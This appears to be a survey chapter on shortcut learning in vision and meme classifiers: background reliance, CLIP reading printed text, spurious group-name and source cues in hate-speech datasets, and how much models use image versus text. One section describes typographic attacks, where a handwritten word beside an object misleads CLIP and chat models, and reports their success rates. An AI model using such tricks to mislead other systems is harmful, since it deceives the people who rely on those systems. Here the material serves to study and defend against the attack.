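To measure this reliance, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone labelled 40–50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers pasted objects onto new backgrounds, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 82.3% of objects on a background from their own class and 76.3% on one from a random class. Both sets contain cut-and-paste flaws, so comparing them isolates the effect of the background better than comparing either with the original photographs.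 Across the networks trained on all of ImageNet, the difference between the two sets was 6 to 14 points.

Training on objects with random backgrounds largely removed the network's reliance on the background. Accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to 15%, close to guessing, and accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points. But the network did worse on ordinary photographs, where the background is helpful.

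More recent models still use backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including CLIP, on objects in increasingly unrelated scenes. Accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds. They measured relatedness by how similarly a set of image classifiers represent two classes. Accuracy followed a different pattern when they used distances from a database of word meanings, so the steady decline applies to visual similarity and not to every kind of mismatch. Some backgrounds, mostly human surroundings, made unrelated objects easier to recognise.

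### Why image encoders learn to read

CLIP can lower its training loss by reading the text in pictures. For each batch of pictures and captions, training raises the similarity between the encodings of true pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Suppose one picture is the cover of a book called *Roses*, with the caption "Roses, a novel". CLIP can find the right caption by recognising a book cover, but it can also match the printed word "Roses" to the same word in the caption. If few other captions in the batch contain that word, the printed word is enough to find the right one.

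Captions often repeat words printed in the picture. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call these parrot captions in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They ran text-recognition software on the nearly two billion pictures in LAION-2B and found text in about 55% of them. In 61% of the pictures with text, the caption repeated at least one of the printed words.

They then painted over the text to measure how much it contributed to CLIP's similarity scores. The average similarity between these pictures and their captions fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas chosen regardless of where the text was lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture.

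LAION's makers used CLIP itself to choose the data, discarding image-caption pairs with a similarity score below 0.28. Parrot captions, which repeat words shown in the image, score higher, so the filter favours them, and models trained on the filtered data are trained even more to read text in images. CC12M, which was collected without a CLIP filter, has fewer parrot captions. There, 6% of caption words also appear in the image, compared with 15% in LAION-2B.

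Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on three million pairs each. They tested how well these models recognised ImageNet objects without further training:

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No printed text | 22.8% |
| Printed text, but no word shared with the caption | 19.3% |
| Every caption word printed in the picture | 1.2% |

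The third row is close to the first, so text in the picture does little harm by itself. The model fails to learn about objects when it can match a picture to its caption just by reading. But reading is also useful. BLIP, another image-text model, answered 19.1% of questions about printed words correctly after pretraining only on pictures with text, against 13.7% after pretraining on pictures without text, though it did slightly worse on general questions about photographs.

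### When a printed word outweighs the object

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each possible label and picks the one most similar to the picture. The model multiplies the similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so with only the labels "clock" and "taxi", a lead of 0.02 gives "taxi" a probability of about 88%. Lin and colleagues found that printed text adds around 0.03 to the average similarity between a picture and a matching caption, so the word "taxi" on a note beside a clock could easily determine the answer.

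Goh and colleagues demonstrated such errors in 2021. According to *QuISE* (2026), Materzyńska and colleagues traced them in 2022 to the image encoder, which mixes written and visual concepts. Researchers now call a misleading word placed in a picture a typographic attack. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it requires no tampering with the training data.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they covered the writing in a second copy of each photograph. The models had to choose between the object and the word, so a score below 50% means the model usually chose the word.

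| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The average drop was 26 points across 99 encoders like the two in the first rows. The LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the top row but do much better than that encoder alone, so its output must still contain information about the object. Larger language models appear to make better use of this information, but not always. Gemma 3 scored 52.0% with 12 billion parameters and 58.1% with 4 billion. The chat models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them made few errors.

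Training data also matter. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 encoders trained on different selections of web data. With the writing visible, the encoder trained on an unfiltered collection scored 88.7%, and the one trained on a subset chosen by CLIP score got 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation, although the filter also changes other things about the data.

Written words could still easily mislead encoders trained on LAION-2B in 2026. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to insert the name of a wrong object realistically into photographs. Five CLIP encoders named the real object in 55–62% of cases and the written one in 31–37%.

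A small part of the encoder seems to process much of the text in an image. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced this processing to certain attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in the later half of CLIP's layers. Switching them off improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 points and lowered it on ordinary pictures by less than one point. Liu and colleagues found such heads by a different method. In one encoder, reducing the text information these heads pass on raised accuracy from 56.6% to 79.1% and cut the share of answers that named the written word from 36.9% to 9.5%.

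The same approach did much less for newer vision-language models. On questions about pictures with misleading text, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 70.1% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 48.2%. Switching off reading heads in the encoders of seven such models raised average scores by at most 1.7 points. Either the method missed many of the relevant heads, or the errors have another source, such as the language model or the difficulty of the questions.

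### What carries over to memes

Disabling an encoder's ability to read makes sense for a model that recognises clocks, but a meme classifier needs the words. The picture of roses with "love the way you smell today" is harmless, but it would not be if the text were a slur. A better fit may be the encoder in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), which takes an instruction along with the picture and can represent either the printed text or the object.

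Comparisons between modalities are harder when the image encoder can read text. A meme classifier that uses CLIP may receive the words through the image as well as the OCR text, so withholding the OCR text may not remove them. A good score from an "image-only" version then doesn't show that it used the picture behind the words. Sharma and Patil's method of dropping the patches under the text avoids much of this problem.

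Misleading labels are also a poor guide to how strongly a meme's text affects its representation. The tests above used short labels that name a competing object, whereas the meme text "love the way you smell today" doesn't name one. This text might shift the encoder's output away from the skunk much less than the word "taxi" shifts it away from a clock.

A classifier that reacts to the presence, font or amount of text in a meme would be using a shortcut, as with the carton watermark. Whether it can learn one depends on the dataset. The presence of text can help separate harmful from harmless examples only if some examples lack text, as they would if ordinary photographs without text were added as harmless examples. Font is an unlikely shortcut in Hateful Memes, because its creators rebuilt all the memes in one format. It could be one in MAMI or HarMeme if the harmful memes came disproportionately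 from sites with their own fonts.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 vision-language models and found that they read printed text almost perfectly and recognised its colour nearly as well, but were poor at identifying font styles. Font is therefore probably a weaker cue than colour for a model that is prompted without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may change that, since training on a small set of artificial examples substantially improved one open model's recognition of typography. If fonts differed between the harmful and harmless memes in a training set, a model fine-tuned on it could learn to classify memes by font.

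Bykov and colleagues' experiment could test whether a classifier reacts to writing regardless of what it says. The test would follow the same procedure as with neutral filler, including the comparison with a blank box, but would use random letters in several fonts and amounts. Random letters have no harmful meaning, so a consistent rise in the harmfulness score would suggest a shortcut.

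## Do meme classifiers take group names and data sources for harm?

The name of a group can be part of what makes a meme hateful, so it is harder to decide whether a classifier that reacts to the name is using a shortcut than when the cue is irrelevant, like a copyright tag on a photo of a horse. In meme datasets, harm labels correlate with particular words and websites, but the evidence that meme classifiers rely on them is mostly single examples and small sets of specially chosen memes. The controlled experiments on group names use text without images.

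### How a word or website becomes linked to the label

Harmful memes are a small share of what people post, so researchers usually search for them instead of labelling a random sample. The search terms then shape the dataset. MMHS150K contains 150,000 tweets with pictures and focuses on tweets that include one of 51 terms from Hatebase, a catalogue of hate speech vocabulary. *A Context-aware Attention and Graph Neural Network-based Multimodal Framework for Misogyny Detection* (2025) uses 3,494 sexist and 10,000 non-hateful tweets from it. If both classes contain such terms, a classifier can learn little from whether a term is present, but it might learn from which term is used. An insult for women would suggest the sexist class, while a racial slur would suggest the non-hateful class.

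Uneven topic coverage has a similar effect. For *What is Beneath Misogyny*, Kanwar, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) collected 2,130 misogynous memes, of which 1,076 are about kitchens and only 199 about shopping. If someone added harmless memes on general topics, a picture of a kitchen would predict misogyny in the combined dataset.

Annotators' habits can also create such links. Kanwar and colleagues gave each of their three annotators a separate subset of memes to sort by topic. If researchers divide harm labelling this way, one strict annotator may label most of the memes from a particular website, and the site's watermark then predicts stricter labels. Having several people label each meme reduces this risk, but a majority vote hides their disagreements. *A Unified Approach for Sexism Detection in Social Media Memes* calls the consensus behind a single label "often artificial".

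### Words and websites in MAMI

Rizzi, Gasparini and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizing misogynous memes*, measured these links in the MAMI dataset. They described each meme by its words and by tags, the names of objects that software detected in the picture. For every meme containing a given word or tag e, they estimated the probability that the meme is misogynous, first with e and then without it. The bias score is the average difference:

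S(e) = average of [P(misogynous | all words and tags) − P(misogynous | all except e)]

The estimate treats words as independent evidence. Suppose a word is nine times as frequent in misogynous memes as in harmless ones. If the rest of a meme puts the probability that it is misogynous at 50%, the word raises it to 90%, a difference of 0.40. If the rest puts it at 90%, the word raises it only to about 99%, a difference of 0.09.

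| | Towards misogynous | Towards harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and insults | dishwasher 0.342, chick 0.293, whore 0.289 | |
| Names of websites | bestdemotivationalposters 0.273, imgur 0.268, motifake 0.259 | memeshappen −0.303, memecrunch −0.186 |
| Other words | diy 0.282 | mcdonald −0.289, ambulance −0.239 |
| Objects in the picture | dishwasher 0.361, broom 0.345 | cat −0.283, dog −0.205 |

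Rizzi and colleagues explain that some websites supplied only misogynous memes. In *Misogynous Memes Recognition*, a later paper from the same group, Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini note that "whore" was one of the search words used to collect the dataset. Their new list also includes "chloroform", which was not a search word, with a score of 0.30.

These scores identify cues available in the dataset but don't measure whether a classifier uses them. To test the classifiers, Rizzi and colleagues assembled 140 memes, half of them misogynous, that contain high-scoring words or objects. One is a harmless joke about using a dishwasher wrongly. Visual BERT's AUROC fell from 0.773 on the ordinary test set to 0.617 on these memes. A model that combined the text with image tags fell from 0.786 to 0.657. A third model, which used the text and an automatic caption of the picture, scored about the same on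 both sets, with 0.757 on the ordinary test set and 0.762 on these memes.

This is the most direct measurement for memes, but it has weaknesses. The 140 memes cover 18 words and objects, so each result rests on few examples. The researchers also chose new memes instead of editing existing ones, and the new memes may be harder for other reasons. The caption model may have got worse too, because its scores for the individual words and objects average about 0.71, not 0.762.

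Balducci and colleagues found a different pattern with simpler classifiers and a similar set of difficult memes. Their combination of text-only models improved from an AUROC of 0.731 on the ordinary test set to 0.761 on the difficult memes, and the version using both modalities from 0.779 to 0.799. Only the image-only version got worse, falling from 0.688 to 0.609. It received only a list of probable objects, and a list such as "woman, dishwasher" could describe a joke about plates or an insult. These results suggest that misleading objects cause more errors than misleading words, at least for models that are given pictures as lists of objects.

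One of their remedies replaces each high-scoring word with a placeholder, but only in training memes with the label that the word predicts. "Dishwasher" then remains only in harmless training memes, so the remedy may reverse the word's link to harm instead of removing it. The remedy raised the combined model's AUROC on the difficult memes to 0.819 and lowered it on ordinary memes to 0.765.

Neither paper reports adding a website's name to an otherwise unchanged meme, which would test that cue directly. The name could plausibly affect the classification, since *SLANT* (2024) reports that harmless logos can lead image-text models to classify harmful content as harmless.

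### Harmless memes flagged as hateful

*On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) examines individual errors that Visual BERT made on the Hateful Memes dataset. It uses Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each word contributes to the output, and looks at which parts of the picture the model linked to each word.

One meme shows a woman with the text "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". Its official label is non-hateful, but Visual BERT classified it as hateful. "Dishwasher" and "sandwich" contributed strongly to the prediction, and both had high attention weights to the woman in the picture. Hee and colleagues infer that the model learned to associate this combination with hate. However, many people would read the meme as a sexist joke about women and housework. The model may have detected that sexism, in which case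 the label is questionable.

The other meme reads "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". Hee and colleagues attribute the error to the word "Islamic". Attention from that word to every part of the picture was low, so they think the bias comes from the text alone. But their paper also discusses hateful memes in the same dataset that insult Muslims with references to goats, so the model may have reacted to "goat" and "Islamic" together. Replacing each word in turn would help separate these explanations.

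These are single cases, so they cannot show how often such errors occur. *Beyond Accuracy* adds another single case, a neutral meme that two older vision-language models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, called hateful. Both justified the label by describing an attack on a religious group, but the meme contains no such attack. The paper attributes the error to the word "Jewish", though a model's justification may not describe what caused its answer.

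Other papers describe the same kind of error more generally. *SAFE-MEME* (2024) attributes the low precision (0.441) of T5-large, a fine-tuned text model, to harmless memes that mention a group. *FBHM* (2026) lists clusters of harmless memes that a model wrongly flagged, several of which name groups. Group names may be especially useful cues in Hateful Memes because most of its hateful memes combine a hateful caption with a harmless picture, according to *Labels or Input?* (2025).

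### Group names in plain text

Text datasets also link group names to hate. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, examined nine such datasets and found over 80 neutral identity words, such as "women", that strongly predict the hateful label. They suggest that this may be partly due to where the posts come from. One dataset comes from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum where people of colour are usually mentioned in hateful contexts.

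Classifiers can make many errors on such words. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on posts written by language models. Among posts about gay people, Perspective, a widely used moderation service, flagged 87 hateful ones correctly and 508 harmless ones wrongly, so only about 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless posts begins "Gay people are awesome". The 508 errors could be a modest share of the harmless posts if there were thousands of them. The posts about other groups also contained different sentences, so comparing groups would not isolate the effect of the group name.

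Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed the second problem by using sentences that differ only in the group they name. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The correct label is the same for all seven versions. In September 2026 they tested four language models from Chinese companies, all of which had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%.

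Changing only the group changed the answer for some of the 325 hateful templates:

| Model | Hateful templates with different answers | Extra misses for women |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | no clear gap |

The last column compares the share of hateful statements about women that a model misses with the average for the other six groups in the same templates. Hy4 missed about 9% for women and about 1% for the other groups. It labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The word "women" therefore made the hateful label less likely, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a classifier that treats every group name as a sign of hate.

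Such a classifier would also flag harmless statements. GLM initially seemed to do so, flagging 10.4% of harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the gap fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

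Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt reduces some errors but not others. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that Llama-3 often flagged harmless text, and did so less when given a definition. In Wang and Song's experiment, a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce the extra misses for women. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

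### Hateful memes from 4chan and harmless ones from Facebook

A meme's source can predict its label even better than a group name can. In *Feels Bad Man* (2022), Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues trained Visual BERT on hateful memes from /pol/, a 4chan board known for far-right content, and harmless memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset.

| | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 3,442 | none |
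| Facebook's dataset | none | 5,481 |

The rule "hateful if the meme is from 4chan" labels all 8,923 memes correctly. As in the earlier example of long texts and harmful meanings, two of the four combinations, here of source and label, never occur. A model could recognise the source by the uniform format of Facebook's memes. Jennifer and colleagues also made a second training set that combines the same harmless memes with 2,778 hateful 4chan memes that have no text. In that set, a model can predict the label just from whether a meme has text.

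The test set appears to be Facebook's own, not a random part of either collection, where a model could have scored perfectly by recognising only the source. The first model found 599 hateful memes with a recall of 0.80, which implies a total of about 750, all from Facebook's dataset. A classifier that recognised only the source would label all of them harmless, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. The actual AUROC was 0.85 for the first training set and 0.81 for the second, so the source cannot explain these scores.

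Surprisingly, both scores are higher than the 0.78 the model reached when trained on Facebook's own hateful and harmless memes. The selection procedure may have helped, because the researchers trained many versions and kept the 27 that did best on Facebook's validation set, which would favour versions that relied less on the source.

The second model may still have relied on the text shortcut. In its training data, only harmless memes contained text, and its recall was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the first model. If the test set was the "unseen" one of 2,000 memes, the first model flagged about 45% as hateful and the second about 37%. Jennifer and colleagues suggest that the second model classified more memes as harmless because all the test memes contained text. The shortcut would have this effect, but the two training sets also contain different hateful memes.

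They conclude from the similar scores that memes can convey hateful views without text, and that pictures alone are as informative as pictures with text. The experiment supports neither claim, though the first may well be true. They left text out of the hateful training memes but not the test memes, so both models still received the text during the test. A better experiment would compare results on the same test memes with and without their text.

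Jennifer and colleagues also trained a different model, UNITER, on Facebook's dataset and tested it on 4chan memes with text. Its AUROC was 0.56, and it detected only 24% of the hateful memes. They conclude that Facebook's dataset does not represent real memes well. The result shows that this model transfers poorly to 4chan, but one cause could be differences in how people labelled the two collections. OCR errors are an unlikely cause because the researchers corrected the OCR text by hand.

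The researchers could have broken the link between source and label with memes they already had. Their 4chan collection included about 1,300 harmless memes with text, and Facebook's training set has 3,019 hateful ones. Adding these would have given the dataset both hateful and harmless memes from each source.

### When is a group name evidence?

Under Kiela and colleagues' definition, an insult can be hateful if it targets Muslims but not if it targets fans of a football club. Changing the group can therefore change the correct label, so a classifier that ignored group names would make mistakes. Slurs are often even stronger evidence of hate than group names.

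Researchers disagree about which correlations to call spurious. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the debate, Gardner and colleagues (2021) say that every correlation between a label and a simple feature, such as a single word, is spurious. Eisenstein (2022) replies that such correlations occur in most classification tasks, and that identifying the harmful ones requires knowledge of the subject.

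Zhang and colleagues measure the "relative spuriousness" of a feature in one dataset. They calculate how much removing the feature lowers the probability of the label in a model trained on that dataset, then subtract the average drop in models trained on each of the nine datasets. If removing a phrase lowers the probability of hate by 0.40 in one model and by 0.05 on average, its relative spuriousness is 0.35. The measure works for the peculiarities of a single dataset, but a group name whose removal lowers the probability by 0.40 in every model would score 0. Zhang and colleagues use the measure for grammatical patterns and identify group names separately.

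A more useful criterion is whether the cue still changes the prediction when the meaning stays the same. It depends on the edit:

| Edit | Correct label | What a changed prediction suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Add a website's name | Stays the same | The model uses the source as a shortcut |
| Replace a group with football fans in a harmless sentence | Stays the same | The model treats the group's name as harm |
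| Replace one protected group with another in a general insult | Stays the same | The model treats the groups differently |
| Replace a protected group with football fans in an insult | May change | Nothing by itself |

Swapping one protected group for another is not enough on its own to show whether a classifier takes group names for harm. Wang and Song's comparison of seven groups would find no difference if the classifier flagged every sentence that named any of them. Replacing the group with football fans in a harmless sentence would reveal the problem.

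The choice of edits matters for training too. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on texts and slightly edited versions with the opposite label. For sexism, the model then missed 33% of sexist posts instead of 64%, but its false-positive rate on posts with gendered words rose from 16% to 37%. For hate speech, the false-positive rate on posts with identity terms rose from 36% to 43%. Edits that change the group correctly teach a model that the name matters, but the model may then give the name too much weight.

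On HateCheck, however, the same training reduced the hate speech model's false positives from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues suggest that this is because 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, such as replacing "hate" with "adore". These edits keep the group but change the label, so the model learns that a group's name alone is not enough to make a text hateful.

It is not always clear whether an edit preserves a meme's meaning. In the meme about goat meat, replacing "Islamic" with "Nordic" would make the statement false and remove a possible allusion to an insult. People therefore need to relabel the edited meme, looking at both the picture and the words.

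The same words can mean different things when a slur is reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems' agreement with the majority label was low (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). WildGuard, a system designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one.

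The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group. The same post could be an insult if an outsider wrote it. The meaning of these posts depends on the speaker as well as the words, so a classifier that receives only the text may not have enough information to label them correctly.

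## Do meme classifiers combine the picture with the text?

A meme's picture can supply context that its words lack, but a classifier may still decide from the words alone. The Hateful Memes dataset was designed so that classifying by text alone would fail on many memes. Classifiers from around 2020 nevertheless seem to have relied mostly on the text. Newer ones score much higher, but many can read the words printed in the picture, so it is harder to tell how much the image and the text each contribute.

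### Memes that share a text but not a label

Annotators made the benign confounders in Hateful Memes by looking for the smallest change to each hateful meme's picture or text that would make it harmless. If no new picture made the meme harmless, the text was probably hateful by itself. Kiela and colleagues call such memes unimodal hate, and in nearly all of them the hate is in the text. The training counts below come from *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020).

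| Type | Label | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal hate (a new picture or a new text makes it harmless) | Hateful | 1,300 | 400 |
| Unimodal hate | Hateful | 1,750 | 100 |
| Benign confounders | Not hateful | 3,200 | 400 |
| Other harmless memes | Not hateful | 2,250 | 100 |

Some later papers describe this design wrongly. Aggarwal and colleagues list the benign confounders as hateful, which would make 90% of the test set hateful instead of half. Papers also name the confounders differently. Kiela and colleagues use "text confounder" for a meme with a new text, while Lippe and colleagues use it for one with the same text and a new picture. The terms "same-text pair" and "same-picture pair" are clearer. A same-text pair puts "love the way you smell today" over a skunk and over roses, and a same-picture pair shows the skunk with that line and with "skunks have a very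 particular smell".

A text-only rule, whether it looks for slurs or group names or counts words, gives both memes in a same-text pair the same label, so it gets exactly one right. Half of the confounders in the test set have a new picture. If the hateful original of each is also in the test set, there are 200 same-text pairs, and no text-only rule can label more than 800 of the 1,000 memes correctly.

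Same-picture pairs do not have this effect on text-only rules. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that most of the replacement texts describe the picture, as the sentence about skunks does. A text-only classifier could therefore learn that descriptions are harmless and get many of these memes right without recognising hate.

A classifier can also get these pairs right by scoring the picture and the text separately and adding the scores, without letting the picture change what the words mean. Suppose a late-fusion model gives one point for the line "love the way you smell today", one for a skunk, and none for roses or the descriptive sentence. If it labels a meme as mean when the total exceeds 1.5, it gets the original and both confounders right. To make every such model fail, a dataset needs swaps like the earlier one between the skunk and tumbleweed memes, where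 each text is mean with one picture and harmless with the other.

Relying on text also helps a classifier more on the training set than on the test set, because unimodal hate makes up 57% of the hateful memes in the training set and 20% in the test set.

### Scores since 2020

Kiela and colleagues published these results for the original test set:

| Input | Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
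| Picture | ResNet-152 | 52.7% | 53.7 |
| Picture | Faster R-CNN | 52.4% | 57.7 |
| Text | BERT | 62.8% | 69.0 |
| Both | Late fusion of ResNet-152 and BERT | 63.2% | 69.3 |
| Both | Visual BERT, pretrained on captioned photographs | 69.5% | 75.4 |
| Both | People | 84.7% | not given |

Late fusion was barely better than using the text alone. Visual BERT gained more, but it was still far below the human annotators. Some papers quote a lower figure for the best model. For example, *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the system that came third in the public competition, gives 64.73%.

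Lippe and colleagues came fourth, with an AUROC of 80.5 on the competition's "unseen" test set. That set is unusually hard for Visual BERT, because 674 of its 2,000 memes are harmless memes that the organisers chose because the model misclassified them. Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, reached 85.8 with a classifier built on CLIP and report a human score of 82.65. The classifier in *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), which adds a fine-tuned language model, has an AUROC of 87.5 and an accuracy of 80.1%.

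These scores are hard to compare because the set-ups differ. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* pools several test sets, and on that pool Hate-CLIPper scores 80.8 instead of 85.8. Newer systems are not always better. In *GatedCLIP*, Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026) report an AUROC of 0.66 for a small CLIP-based model, lower than that of the text-only BERT from 2020.

We can't infer from a higher overall score how well a classifier does on same-text pairs. Lippe and colleagues found that UNITER, an early-fusion model similar to Visual BERT, did well on same-picture pairs but poorly on same-text pairs. They concluded that it relied more on the text.

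Several attempts to make UNITER use the picture more did not improve its performance. Showing it the confounders with new pictures three times as often barely changed the validation AUROC of a ten-model ensemble (79.8 before, 79.6 after). Training the model to rank the hateful meme in each same-text pair above the harmless one lowered the test score from 79.1 to 78.1. Randomly switching off more of the attention between words did not help either.

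UNITER's errors suggest that a model gains little from a picture when it cannot identify who is in it, however often it is trained on the picture and text together. UNITER did not recognise Anne Frank, and it failed on memes that required identifying Muslims, wheelchair users or the Ku Klux Klan.

### Moving classifiers between datasets

Aggarwal and colleagues studied the same question by training three classifiers on each of three datasets and testing them on all three. The classifiers were VisualBERT (their spelling), UNITER and a middle-fusion model built from RoBERTa and ResNet. The scores are macro F1:

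| Model | Trained on | HarMeme | MAMI | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | HarMeme | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| | MAMI | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| | Hateful Memes | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| UNITER | HarMeme | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| | MAMI | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| | Hateful Memes | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa + ResNet | HarMeme | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| | MAMI | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| | Hateful Memes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

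On average, macro F1 fell by about 0.28 when classifiers were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Part of the fall is because the datasets define their labels differently. VisualBERT trained on MAMI scored 0.393 on HarMeme, the same as labelling every meme harmless, perhaps because it found almost no misogyny in memes about COVID-19.

The researchers then compared these models with classifiers not trained on memes. They trained BERT and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on 107,000 posts from nine text-only hate speech datasets, and also tested Perspective, the moderation service. For each meme classifier, the table gives the better of its two scores from training on another dataset. For the last row, the researchers added an automatic description of the picture to the text.

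| Classifier | Input | HarMeme | MAMI | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Picture and text | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| UNITER | Picture and text | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BERT | Text | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | Text | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine | Text | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| BERT | Text and caption | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that only the text enables meme classifiers to generalise. But most of these classifiers did little better than a coin toss, which gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 on the two balanced datasets and 0.49 on HarMeme. Similar scores near chance don't show that the classifiers used the same information. Only VisualBERT on MAMI and UNITER on HarMeme did clearly better, and both used pictures as well as text.

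A third experiment tests the use of the picture more directly. The researchers took 100 hateful memes of famous people and made harmless versions. In some they changed the text with a program that rewrites sentences, and in others they replaced the person, for instance Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler. They tested only the RoBERTa and ResNet model:

| Trained on | New text, same picture | New picture, same text |
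|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MAMI | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The model trained on Hateful Memes responded to changes in the text much more reliably than to changes in the picture. When same-text pairs contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless memes, a classifier that uses only the text has a macro F1 between 0.33 and 0.50, so the score of 0.43 is what we would expect if the model ignored the picture. The score of 0.17 is below that range, which suggests that the test sets were not balanced. The differences within a row are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

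The test is also hard because the model must recognize the people shown. ResNet was trained on photographs of objects and may not usefully distinguish Anne Frank from Hitler. Like UNITER's errors, the result could reflect poor recognition rather than a learned reliance on text over images.

### Measuring each modality's share

Accuracy may not show which modality a model uses. If a classifier gives the wrong label because it misreads a picture, the label may still be wrong after the picture is removed. Accuracy then stays the same, even though the picture affected the output. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) therefore measures changes in the model's output, whether or not the output is correct.

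Their method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players. Here the players are the pieces of text and the patches of the picture. Let f(S) be the model's output when it sees only the set of inputs S, with the rest masked. With n inputs in total, the contribution of input j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with j) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. This is the average change in the output when j appears, over all the orders in which the inputs could appear.

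Suppose we treat the skunk meme's text as one input and its picture as another, and the model's score is 0.1 with both masked, 0.3 with the text alone, 0.2 with the picture alone and 0.8 with both. The text raises the score by 0.2 if it is added before the picture and by 0.6 if it is added after, an average of 0.4. The picture raises it by 0.1 if added before the text and by 0.5 if added after, an average of 0.3. The two averages add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

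MM-SHAP then divides the text's contributions by the total, ignoring plus and minus signs:

text share = Σ|φ_j| over the text / Σ|φ_j| over all inputs

For the skunk meme this is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. A real meme has too many subsets to try them all, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample. They also cut the picture into about as many patches as the text has pieces, usually 16, so that neither modality has many more inputs than the other.

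The experiments used ordinary photographs with captions and questions, not memes. CLIP relied about equally on pictures and text, LXMERT relied more on pictures, and versions of ALBEF relied more on text. Image-text models therefore do not all rely more on text.

Aggarwal and colleagues applied the method to their RoBERTa and ResNet model and found an average text share of 83%. When they added automatic captions to the memes' text during training, the share fell to 52%. They suggest that the model learned to match the caption with the parts of the picture it describes. But the classifier performed worse when they both trained and tested it with captions, with a macro F1 of 0.48 on Hateful Memes, compared with 0.62 without captions.

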